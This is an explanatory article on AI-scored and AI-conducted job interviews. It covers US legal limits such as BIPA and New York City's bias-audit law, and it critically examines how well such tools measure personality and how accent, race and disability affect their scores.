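# AI Video Interviews in Hiring: Legal and Ethical Limits and New York City's Bias-Audit Law

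## How AI video interviews work and the terms used to judge them

An AI video interview is a job interview that software scores or, in newer products, conducts. The older form is the asynchronous video interview, in which the candidate records answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Employers use it mostly for early screening, when there are more applicants than recruiters can talk to. HireVue, a vendor in Salt Lake City, had hosted more than 40 million video interviews for over 1,100 customers, according to its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025).

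Several US states and cities now regulate such tools. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers such as face geometry or voiceprints. New York City has enforced Local Law 144 of 2021 since July 2023. That law requires a bias audit and notice to candidates for any "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT), which is roughly software whose output substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. How either law applies to a given interview depends on what the software measures and what the recruiter does with the result.

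### From recording to score

Suppose a woman applies for a customer service job at a company that uses HireVue. Before the interview, she sees a consent statement. If she accepts AI scoring, she typically records answers to four to six questions and plays two or three short games, which takes 15 to 25 minutes in all. If she declines, she answers the same questions and a recruiter rates her on the same scale. HireVue recommends unlimited preparation time and retries, but the employer chooses the settings.

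Software then turns her speech into text. Engineers measure its accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words she spoke. HireVue reports an average rate below 10 percent for English in the United States with its supplier, Rev.ai, compared with roughly 5 to 10 percent for human transcribers. At 10 percent, a 150-word answer contains about 15 errors, which carry over into every later step that relies on the text.

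The next step converts the interview into features, which are numbers that describe some aspect of it. Vendors seldom publish theirs in full. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, did so for models they built from 1,073 mock interviews:

- From the words, they took the length of the answer, the share of long words, counts of single words and two-word phrases, and counts for some 70 word categories such as anxiety.
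- From the voice, they took pitch, loudness, speaking rate, hoarseness and the length of unvoiced stretches, which reflects pauses.
- From the face, they took head position and the intensity of 19 "action units", each a movement of particular facial muscles, such as the one that pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile.

Other systems also analyze gaze. HireVue's current product uses only the transcript and no longer counts words. It passes each answer through a version of RoBERTa, an open-source language model from Meta, which represents the answer as 768 numbers. None of these numbers has a plain meaning on its own, so HireVue's staff explain a score by removing sentences from the answer and measuring how much the score changes.

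A statistical model combines the features. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Each x is a feature and each b is a weight. Training means finding weights that bring the score close to a target value, y, which somebody has already attached to each interview in the training set. Hickman and colleagues used a method called elastic net regression, which picks the weights that minimise

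Σ(yᵢ − scoreᵢ)² + λ[α Σ|bⱼ| + (1 − α) Σbⱼ²]

The sum on the left is the total error across the training interviews. The bracketed term penalises large weights, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets how readily it reduces the weights of weak features to zero. HireVue uses a regression that also penalises score differences between demographic groups.

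In the extraversion models that Hickman and colleagues trained on interviewers' ratings, voice features carried 38 percent of the weight on average, words 34 percent and facial features 28 percent. Longer, louder and faster answers raised the score, as did a smile that varied in intensity. In the agreeableness models, words carried 87 percent of the weight, and phrases containing "help" raised the score in all three samples.

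HireVue advises employers to show recruiters a much simpler result, with tiers in place of the numbers. HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2022) describes an arrangement in which the recruiter advances candidates in the top tier (67 to 100 percent) and watches the interviews of those in the middle tier (36 to 66 percent) before deciding. The recruiter watches interviews from the low tier (0 to 33 percent) only if there are too few candidates, and otherwise puts those candidates on hold or rejects them. A person makes each of these decisions, but can reject a low-tier candidate without watching the interview.

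### What developers train the models to predict

The meaning of a score depends on y, the measure the model is trained to predict. For y, developers can use human ratings of interviews, candidates' own answers to a personality questionnaire, or records of how people later performed at work.

HireVue trains its models on human ratings. About 60 trained raters scored recorded answers on a five-level scale, from novice to expert, that described typical behaviour at each level. Two or three raters scored each answer, and the company re-scored or removed answers on which they disagreed widely. Across 99,411 responses, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.69 with the raters' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement in ordering and 0 is none. The square of 0.69 is about 0.48, so the models account for roughly half of the variation in the ratings. If HireVue also re-scored or removed disputed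 answers in its test data, the correlation somewhat overstates how closely the models match raters on answers that are hard to score.

The people whose ratings are used to train a model need not be experts. *Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance* (2015) trained its models on the opinions of crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Other models predict the hiring decision directly. *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (2020) describes an earlier model that sorts candidates into "hire" and "not hire".

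A model of this kind reproduces its raters' preferences. If the raters marked down hesitant speakers, the trained model will mark down hesitant applicants too. HireVue maintains that its scores resemble those of expert interviewers "but without the unconscious biases". This claim is only partly convincing, because the error term moves scores towards the raters' judgments, including their prejudices, and the group penalty can counteract this only where the developer knows who belongs to which group. HireVue describes checks for gender, age and race or ethnicity, but a penalty based on those categories does not ensure that disabled candidates are scored fairly.

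Questionnaires avoid the rater's prejudices and bring in the candidate's self-image instead, along with the temptation to give flattering answers when a job is at stake. The two targets can differ a great deal. In the interviews that Hickman and colleagues collected, people's ratings of their own conscientiousness had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the ratings that interviewers gave them. Two products could both report "conscientiousness" and rank the same applicants in almost unrelated orders. (The models trained on self-ratings were also much less accurate.)

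Employers care most about job performance, but it is the hardest target to obtain. An older HireVue help page describes comparing each candidate with "top performers for the same position", using around 25,000 data points that included voice tone, facial expressions and eye movements. But a company has performance records only for people it hired, and who counts as a top performer often depends on a manager's opinion. If a firm has mostly hired and praised one kind of person, a model trained on its records will score similar candidates higher.

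Vendors' accuracy figures therefore need careful reading. In a summary of its assessment science, HireVue reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.74 between interview scores and trained raters' scores, and 0.25 to 0.49 between interview scores and "various job-related outcomes". Squaring the second range shows that interview scores account for 6 to 24 percent of the variation in those outcomes. That may still be useful for screening, but it is much less than a reader might expect from the rater figures.

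### Four kinds of product

Legally, a great deal turns on which parts of the recording the software analyses, and vendors differ widely on this.

Face analysis carries the heaviest legal burden because face geometry counts as a biometric identifier under BIPA. HireVue stopped using it in March 2020, as SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reported. Candidates sued over the earlier product, and in February 2024 a federal court in Illinois let most of their claims proceed, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

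Some vendors still offer tools that assess how candidates look and sound. Harper's *Deep AI Score Breakdown*, a help page for the vendor Interviewer.AI that was online in October 2026, lists dress, grooming, eye contact and posture as parts of a "professionalism" score, and facial expression as part of "sociability". The same company's *Explainable AI* page gives "emotional state" as an input to the final score. This brings the product close to what some laws call emotion recognition, which means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. SAP's *Streamline hiring with AI-driven video screening*, a software listing online in August 2026, advertises a tool that analyses facial expressions, tone and language and then ranks candidates. PMaps markets personality assessment from language, voice and body movement. A guide from the large test publisher SHL (2023) describes optional scoring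 of facial expressions and voice tonality, though SHL may have changed the product since. Researchers are also still developing the method. In *E-AVI*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2026) combine words, vocal delivery and visual behaviour in one scoring system.

Voice analysis usually comes with face analysis, as it does at Interviewer.AI, but it can also appear where buyers might not expect it. In its AI Readiness Guide for corporate buyers, HireVue stresses that its AI-scored interviews ignore tone, accent and speech patterns. But the guide also lists a spoken-English score, in another HireVue product, that evaluates fluency and pronunciation. Because a vendor's general assurance may cover only some of its products, an employer or auditor has to ask about the particular product and its settings.

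HireVue now scores recorded interviews using only the transcript. VidCruiter similarly promises, on its *Powered by AI* page, to evaluate what the candidate said and not how they said it. Talent Select AI infers personality and motivation from the words in a transcript, according to SHRM's *Employers fear using AI candidate assessments*. These products don't measure the face, but they still record it, and they process the voice to transcribe the answers.

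Live AI interviewers, the newest kind, use large language models to ask questions and follow up on the answers by chat, voice or video. HireVue (2026) launched a voice-based one on June 18, 2026. According to HireVue's *AI Interviewer* page, the software drafts questions and a scoring rubric from the job description, and the employer edits and approves them. An AI agent then conducts the interview, compares each response with the rubric and sends scores to the recruiter. Zoom sells a comparable product called BrightHire Screen, which produces ranked output, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers AI-led voice interviews in Amazon Connect Talent.

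Employers have adopted AI interviews most widely for high-volume hiring, such as frontline and campus recruiting, according to *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, a July 2026 article from SHRM, the trade association for human resources staff. Some of these systems rephrase questions or switch languages partway through. That can help a candidate who is struggling, but it also means that two applicants for the same job may get different interviews, which makes their scores harder to compare.

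Conducting an interview and scoring it are separate tasks. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs got a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Humans assessed all the applicants and made the hiring decisions. Candidates interviewed by the AI were more likely to receive offers and to stay in the job. This is good evidence for using AI to conduct interviews, but the experiment did not test how well AI scores applicants.

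### Discrimination, impact ratios and validity

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race, for example by using a model that subtracts points for being a woman. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without a job-related justification. A model that rewarded loud voices could produce disparate impact if women in the applicant pool spoke more quietly and loudness was irrelevant to the job. Interviewer.AI describes its models as "blind" to age, gender and ethnicity. Leaving out these characteristics helps against a claim of disparate treatment but does little to prevent disparate impact, because other features can act as proxies for them.

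Measuring impact starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's candidates whom the tool advances or places in a given class. Dividing a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance:

- men's selection rate = 50 / 100 = 0.50
- women's selection rate = 40 / 100 = 0.40
- women's impact ratio = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

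Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in this example is exactly 0.8. If 39 women had advanced, it would have been 0.78. The ratio does not account for sample size. If 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women advanced, it would also be 0.80, but a different result for one woman could change it to 0.60 or 1.00. For this reason, HireVue also runs statistical tests such as Fisher's exact test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate impact ratios but does not require the ratios to be at least 0.8.

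Validity is the extent to which evidence supports using a score for its stated purpose. It is separate from impact. Over many candidates, a coin toss would advance every group at about the same rate, with impact ratios near 1, but it would be useless for choosing staff. Validity is also specific to each use of a score. Hickman and colleagues point out that some vendors train a model on one set of questions and let employers substitute their own, although professional testing standards call for new evidence after such a major change.

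### Who is responsible for what

The vendor builds the model, tests it and supplies documentation. The employer chooses the questions and cut-offs and decides whom to reject. Local Law 144 also requires the employer to have a bias audit and notify candidates. A vendor's favorable test results may not hold at the employer's cut-off, because the same scores can give an impact ratio above 0.8 at one cut-off and below 0.8 at another. According to HireVue's guide, the main burden of compliance falls on the employer, an interpretation that favors vendors such as HireVue.

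An independent auditor compares the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) writes and enforces the rules for Local Law 144, while the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces federal discrimination law.

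## Checking whether personality can be inferred from face and voice

Many interview products report personality traits, and an employer that uses them needs evidence that each score reflects the trait in its label. Psychologists usually describe personality by the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and openness to experience. A trait is a lasting disposition, so a score that measures one should pass four tests:

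- Stability: a person who repeats the interview some days later gets a similar score.
- Agreement: the score resembles the result of a personality questionnaire and the judgment of people who watched the candidate.
- Separation: an extraversion score follows extraversion more closely than it follows openness or general likeability.
- Prediction: people with higher scores later do the job better.

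Researchers report most of these results as correlations, written r. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 0.3², or 9 percent, of the variation. Another way to read r is to ask how often someone in the top half on one measure is also in the top half on the other. If both measures follow a bell curve, that share is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

At r = 0 the share is 50 percent, as in a coin toss. It rises to 60 percent at r = 0.3, 67 percent at 0.5 and 75 percent at 0.7.

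### Stability across repeated interviews

Hickman and colleagues trained models on three sets of mock interviews, one with 324 online crowd workers and two with 432 and 317 students. They then asked 99 other students to answer the same questions twice, usually about 11 days apart, and scored both recordings. The table shows the results for models trained on interviewers' ratings. The last column gives the models' average agreement with those ratings on interviews not used in training.

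| Trait | Same model, repeated interview | Different models, repeated interview | Agreement with interviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Emotional stability | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The average in the first column is about 0.5, so roughly one in three candidates who scored in the top half the first time would land in the bottom half the second time. Personality questionnaires are much more consistent, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.83 over six years in one study. Human interviews are less consistent, at 0.26 to 0.35, but those interviews took place a year apart. Some of the change is legitimate, because a candidate may tell a different story on another day, but the employer sees only one recording.

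Low reliability also limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. In standard measurement theory, the maximum correlation is the square root of the score's reliability. For emotional stability, that maximum is √0.23, or about 0.48, and the actual correlation will usually be far lower.

The second column is relevant to choosing between vendors. Hickman and colleagues scored the first interview with one model and the second with another. The models were trained on different people and questions but with the same list of possible features. Changing the model hardly mattered for extraversion. For emotional stability, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.05, so two similar products could rank the same applicants in almost unrelated orders.

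### Glasses, bookshelves and file formats

An auditor can also test stability by changing something irrelevant and checking whether the score changes. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) did this in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* with Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial tools that infer personality from résumés and online profiles. Crystal often gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI linked people to data that often belonged to somebody else, and the false links persisted. The auditors concluded that neither tool was stable enough to count as a valid test. Their method needs no access to the vendor's model. It can rule a tool out but can't show that the tool measures personality, because software that gave every applicant the same score would also be stable.

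Neither product analyses recordings. In 2021 journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, a public broadcaster in Munich, ran a similar test on one that does, from the local start-up Retorio. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* describes what happened:

- An actress appeared less conscientious with glasses and much less neurotic with a headscarf.
- A darkened copy of a Black woman's video produced lower agreeableness and higher neuroticism.
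- A man with a bookshelf or art behind him scored as much more conscientious and less neurotic than he did against a plain wall.
- Changes to the sound had little effect, although the voice supposedly informed the assessment.

The darkened video is the best controlled of these comparisons, because the woman's words and behaviour were the same in both copies. The actress may have varied her delivery a little between outfits. The test also covered only a few people and one product, which Retorio may since have changed. But a bookshelf cannot change how conscientious a person is, so the result makes it doubtful that the product was measuring personality.

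Retorio replied that factors such as glasses count "just like in a normal job interview". That fairly describes how interviewers behave, but it in effect concedes that the tool measures first impressions rather than personality. A vendor should sell such a tool as a measure of first impressions.

### Agreement with questionnaires and observers

The models that Hickman and colleagues trained on candidates' answers to personality questionnaires mostly failed. On new interviews with different questions, their average correlations with those answers were between 0.07 and 0.09, which means they explained less than 1 percent of the variation. The models trained on interviewers' ratings averaged 0.37, which corresponds to about 14 percent.

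The researchers compared the software with a single human rater, whose consistency with other raters was 0.46 in the first set of interviews. The extraversion models beat that standard, the conscientiousness models came close, and the emotional stability models fell well short. This makes sense because a short recording shows talkativeness and energy but reveals little of a person's private worries.

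A personality model developed on one kind of text may not work on another. In *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019) applied a ready-made tool, developed on Twitter posts, to interview transcripts. They found no evidence of validity for extraversion or conscientiousness, and the correlations for neuroticism were in the opposite direction from what theory predicts.

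Better questions can make more of a person visible. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AVI-Personality*, recruited 646 American adults to apply for a fictitious management traineeship. Each answered two general questions and four aimed at particular traits, such as how typical a disorganised workspace was of them. At least three psychologists, after nine hours of training, rated each person. On the targeted questions, their ratings correlated with the candidates' questionnaires as follows:

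- extraversion: 0.42
- conscientiousness: 0.41
- agreeableness: 0.25
- honesty-humility, a sixth trait in the model they used: 0.22

The correlation for conscientiousness is far above the 0.09 between candidates' and interviewers' ratings in the earlier study by Hickman and colleagues. The two studies also differed in their raters, questionnaires and participants, so the interview questions may explain only part of the gap. Even with purpose-built interviews, trained observers' ratings accounted for only 5 to 18 percent of the variation in how candidates described themselves. A model trained to imitate such observers will reproduce their disagreement with candidates' questionnaire answers.

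### Separating traits from a general impression

A tool's scores could correlate with interviewers' ratings on all five traits even if it only detected who makes a good impression. To check for this, researchers compare correlations for matching traits, such as the software's and the interviewers' ratings of extraversion, with those for mismatched traits. In the new interviews, Hickman and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.37 for matching traits and about 0.20 for mismatched ones, so the models had learned something specific to each trait.

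The margin was thinner inside the software's own results. Its scores for two different traits correlated at about 0.30 on average, which is close to the 0.37 for a true match. With the models from the third set of interviews, different traits resembled each other more than they resembled the interviewers' ratings of the same trait. (An earlier study of human personality interviews had done worse on this test.)

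Professional recruiters also have trouble rating traits separately. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, five recruiters with an average of about two years' experience scored integrity, collegiality, social versatility, development orientation and overall performance. The five scores reduced to a single statistical factor. A dashboard that shows four competencies as separate bars may therefore be repeating one overall impression, particularly if the model was trained on recruiters' ratings.

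### Prediction of job performance

Hickman and colleagues collected mock interviews in which no one was hired, so they could not test whether the scores predict job performance. They used grades and test results as an initial substitute. Together, the model scores accounted for 6 percent of the variation in high-school grades in one student group and about 3 percent in the other, which was too little to rule out chance with confidence. For college grades, the figure was 1 or 2 percent in both groups.

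The individual correlations are also unusual for a personality test. In earlier research, conscientiousness is the trait that best predicts grades, but when the models trained on the crowd workers scored the first student group, extraversion correlated more strongly with high-school grades (0.22, against 0.11 for conscientiousness). Some scores did add information beyond human ratings, most clearly for mathematics test results, so they evidently measure something useful, though not necessarily the trait they are named after.

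The results from Zhang and colleagues look much stronger. Observers' ratings of personality accounted for 18 to 27 percent of the variation in recruiters' scores for competencies and overall performance, while candidates' questionnaires accounted for only 3 to 11 percent. But the recruiters had watched the same interviews as the observers, and a warm, fluent speaker would impress both groups. The comparison therefore shows that the two groups reacted alike and gives no information about later job performance.

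Published tests against real job performance remain few and small. HireVue has reported correlations between its interview scores and job-related outcomes, but these are not evidence for another vendor's personality scores. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, which examines scores meant to work across jobs and organisations, describes "a dearth of published empirical research" on interview scoring. Personality may also not be the best thing to measure. Hickman and colleagues note that cognitive ability and interpersonal skills tend to predict performance better than broad personality traits do. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, have since examined whether software can score cognitive ability from recordings.

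### Reading emotion from a face

Some products classify facial movements as emotions, then infer personality traits from those emotions. Interviewer.AI's "emotional state" is one example, and *EMMR* (2026) proposes emotion as an intermediate step in scoring personality from interviews. This approach needs separate evidence that a scowl indicates anger, that anger during an interview indicates a lasting disposition, and that the disposition matters for the job.

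The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors challenged the first of these links in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a long review of the research. Software can read anger from a scowl only if people usually scowl when they are angry and usually don't when they aren't. The review found facial movements too unreliable for this. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), Barrett and her colleagues warned that software used to track job applicants may detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning. Interviews make the problem worse because nervous candidates have good reason to look calm.

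Barrett's group later studied photographs of well-known actors portraying emotions. Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* reports that the actors posed the same emotion in many ways, and that similar poses did not reliably express the same emotion. Emotion should have been easier to read from the actors' faces than from a job applicant's, because the actors were trying to convey it.

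HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis followed what Fortune (2021) called "heated criticism" of its scientific validity and potential for bias.

Faces can still provide some information. Hickman and colleagues avoided emotion labels for the reasons Barrett gives and used raw facial muscle movements instead. Those movements helped predict interviewers' impressions of how extraverted a candidate was, which does not require assumptions about what the candidate felt. For most other traits, the face added little. In the conscientiousness models, facial features carried 9 percent of the weight and voice carried 36 percent. In the emotional stability and openness models, words carried at least 80 percent.

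Zhang and colleagues compared systems that used text, sound, video or a combination to predict observers' ratings. The combined systems did best, but only modestly better than good text-based ones. On this evidence, an employer that analysed faces and voices as well as the transcript would gain little accuracy and take on an extra legal and practical burden.

### Personality from photographs

The strongest evidence that personality can be inferred from faces comes from economists. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used software to infer the Big Five personality traits from facial images of 96,000 MBA graduates and compared the results with LinkedIn career data. These "Photo Big 5" scores predicted school rank, pay, job changes and career advancement about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. They were only weakly related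 to test scores, so they were not just an indirect measure of academic ability.

The study also found that people tended to enter occupations where their inferred traits were valued, and earned more when they did. This supports the personality interpretation, because if the software detected only good looks, one might expect the same advantage in every occupation.

Several things could also explain a link between face and character. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* lists genes and hormones that affect both, and how other people treat someone because of their looks. For example, a child who seems approachable may get more practice at being sociable.

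A better objection to the project than comparing it to phrenology is that a face can predict a career without revealing personality. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* makes the phrenology comparison, referring to the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, but this does not explain the correlations.

Suppose the software has learned nothing about extraversion but reacts to grooming, and its "extraversion" score has a correlation of 0.5 with grooming. Suppose also that employers reward grooming, so that it has a correlation of 0.3 with pay. If nothing else connects the score to pay, the two will still correlate:

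0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

With 96,000 people, a correlation of even 0.01 would be statistically significant, so the large sample does not help distinguish between the two explanations. Race, age, social class and photograph quality could all have the same effect as grooming, and statistical controls can remove the influence of those that researchers measure well. Success could also come first, if a promoted manager then pays for a better portrait. Even the match between trait and occupation may arise because sales departments and laboratories reward different looks.

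Even with career data, researchers would still need to compare the software's scores with questionnaire results and observers' ratings to show that it measures a trait. They would need to use several photographs of each person, taken in different conditions.

An employer may not care what the score measures as long as it predicts performance, but the vendor then has to drop the personality label and show that the score does so for the job at hand. Pay and seniority are poor substitutes for performance, since they partly reflect how earlier employers reacted to the same face. Guenzel and colleagues warn that screening by such scores raises concerns about statistical discrimination and individual autonomy, which would remain even if the scores were accurate.

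### Language models that score interviews

Most of the results above come from models that count words and measure sounds. Large language models can interpret a whole answer and don't need retraining for each new set of questions. In *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much these abilities help. Their system turns a recording into text, including descriptions of the voice and visible behaviour. It then finds five human-scored interviews from another study and gives them as examples to three open-weight language models. Each model scores the candidate from 1 to 5, and the system averages the scores.

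On 644 interviews, the examples cut the mean squared error (the average squared gap between software and human scores) from 0.41 to 0.23. Its square root, a measure of the typical error, fell from about 0.64 to 0.48 points on the five-point scale. In a second test, on 677 interviews, the mean squared error fell from 0.20 to 0.17. This is progress for employers that write their own questions, because older methods needed new human ratings each time.

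Scoring directly from video or sound went much worse. One small model given the video had a squared error for extraversion of 0.26 in the first set of interviews and 1.31 in the second. A model given the audio had an average squared error of 1.40 in the first set, so it typically missed by more than a full point. Stronger models may well do better. GPT-5, since superseded by newer OpenAI models, had an error of 0.65 in the first set when given only the text descriptions and no examples.

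A program can have a low error without being able to tell candidates apart. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, a program that gives every candidate the average rating has a mean squared error of 0.25 but ranks nobody. Examples can also reduce a model's error by teaching it how generous the human raters were, without making it better at distinguishing candidates. To judge a screening tool, an employer also needs the correlation between the tool's ratings and human ratings for each trait.

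The three language models' scores did not always match one another either. The reliability of a single model's score, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged across traits from 0.27 to 0.68 in the first test and from 0.50 to 0.83 in the second. If a vendor replaces the underlying model, candidates' ranks may change even if the product's name and rubric stay the same.

Language models adapt to new questions more easily than earlier software, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that much of what observers react to is in the words. Three researchers worked on both 2026 studies, so the studies are not independent confirmations. Both measure how closely the software matches human ratings, but neither tests whether people who score higher do better work.

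### What an employer should ask the vendor to show

The vendor should supply separate evidence for each score that the employer will see, from the version of the product on sale.

| Ask for | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|
| The measure the model learned to predict, who produced it and how well the raters agreed | The model learned from experts or from millions of interviews |
| Correlations for people who repeated the interview on another day | The same file gets the same score twice |
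| Agreement with questionnaires and observers, trait by trait, on new people and questions | One average accuracy figure for all traits |
| Correlations among the product's own trait scores | A separate definition for each trait |
| Scores for the same answers with different lighting, backgrounds, glasses and microphones | A promise that the software ignores appearance |
| Correlations with later performance in a similar job | Customer testimonials, links to pay, or agreement with recruiters who saw the same video |

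For the last item, the employer should ask how many people the study covered and who judged their performance. A correlation of 0.3 from 25 employees has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.62, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. With 200 employees, the interval narrows to about 0.17 to 0.42. The managers who judged performance should not have seen the interview scores, since a high score might have influenced their opinion.

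Hickman and colleagues advise employers to analyse the job first and establish which traits, if any, it requires. That analysis also matters if a rejected candidate later challenges the tool in court. If the vendor tunes the model for each customer, each tuned version is a new test and needs new evidence.

An employer can check some of this before signing a contract. It can ask volunteers to record the same interview twice, a week or two apart, and submit copies with a different background or a darker picture. Fifty volunteers would be too few to estimate precisely how stable the results are, but enough to identify a product that changes the ranking of half of them between versions.

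## Checking how accent, race and disability affect scores

A score can be accurate for most candidates and still be wrong for a particular group. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) traces this to two causes. The software can miss something relevant, such as a key word in an answer, or pick up something irrelevant, such as an accent. Either can happen in the recording, the transcript, the analysis of face and voice, or the human ratings used for training, and the error then affects every later stage.

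### Errors in the transcript

Even a product that ignores face and tone depends on a transcript. In the best-known test of speech recognition by race, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) ran recordings of Black and white Americans through five commercial systems. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average word error rate in that test was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. In a 150-word answer, that is more than 50 errors for a Black speaker and fewer than 30 for a white speaker. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) notes that the gap was just as large when speakers used identical phrases, so the main cause was pronunciation rather than vocabulary.

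Speech recognition has improved since then, but the gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available systems on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same sentences. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. With the most accurate system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the rate was 8.5 percent for Black speakers and 2.8 percent for white speakers. With OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, the rates were 10.2 and 9.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

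A Black candidate would get a better transcript from Qwen than from Whisper, but the Qwen transcript would still contain three times as many errors as a white candidate's. Screening ranks candidates against each other, so an employer should ask for each group's error rate as well as the ratio between them. Sentences read aloud are also easier to transcribe than conversation. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a research review, cites a study of home healthcare in which an Amazon system had a median error rate of 50 percent for Black patients and 33 percent for white patients.

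Foreign and regional accents can cause larger gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English, and it narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. These gaps are worst cases by design, so most accents would show a smaller one.

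Upgrading a speech recognition model can make its transcripts less accurate. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper's error rate on Indian-accented English was 13 percent for the medium version and 19 percent for a larger one, large-v3. Half of large-v3's errors were words it had added. Most of these were repetitions or grammatical filler, but about one in ten changed the meaning. In one case, "Perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", which a recruiter reading the transcript would have no reason to doubt.

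Dialect also affects error rates. Mojarad and Tang analysed 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", is a regular feature of African American English, and it raised the error rate across the whole utterance. Dropping the final consonant of a word such as "test" mostly affected that word alone. Larger models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

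Speech affected by a disability is even harder to transcribe. According to the healthcare review, general-purpose systems need special adaptation to transcribe atypical speakers reliably, including people with dysarthria, the slurred or weak speech that a stroke can cause. Long pauses can also cause errors. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence into recordings, the small version of Whisper made about four times as many errors on African-accented speech, while its errors on Canadian speech barely changed. The silences were artificial, but people who stammer or search for words after a stroke also pause for long stretches.

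A word error rate does not reveal how much a candidate's score changes. To measure that, an auditor can have a person correct the transcripts and then score each answer twice:

transcription penalty = score from corrected transcript − score from software transcript

Suppose mishearing lowers scores by an average of 1 point for candidates with a standard accent and 6 points for candidates with an Indian accent. It then accounts for 5 points of any gap between the two groups' average scores, enough to move a candidate from 70 to 65 and out of HireVue's top tier.

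### Faces, eye contact and fluency

Software that reads emotions can rate the same facial expression differently depending on the person's race. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) submitted photographs of professional basketball players to two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both rated Black players as showing more negative emotion than white players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even after Rhue accounted for how much they smiled. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as their smiles widened.

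These results come from photographs rather than interviews, and the services may have changed since 2018. But candidates often look neutral while they think about a question. If Microsoft's pattern held in interviews, a Black candidate would have to smile more than a white candidate to avoid a negative reading.

Software that measures facial muscle movements without naming emotions can still misjudge people with facial differences. A stroke can paralyze one side of the face, so the software may register a sincere smile as a weak one. The extraversion models that Hickman and colleagues built give higher scores for varied smiles and fast speech, so they could mark down candidates with facial paralysis or a stammer, although neither condition makes a person less sociable.

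Some products score candidates on whether they follow social norms. Interviewer.AI counts eye contact towards "professionalism", yet many autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable or distracting. A more accurate camera would not help them, because the product is designed to reward eye contact.

Human raters can apply the same norms without writing them down. Booth and colleagues recommend training raters, recruiting a diverse panel and checking how well its members agree. But agreement alone is weak protection against bias, because the whole panel may prefer fluent speakers.

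### Language models that score transcripts

Wording also varies with a candidate's background. For *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues collected recorded interviews from 100 job seekers in the UK and Ireland and 100 in India. They replaced names and places with placeholders and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to score the transcripts on four qualities, including hireability and storytelling. The Indian transcripts scored lower on all four, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for features such as sentence length and vocabulary. Inserting names that signalled gender, caste or region made no significant difference.

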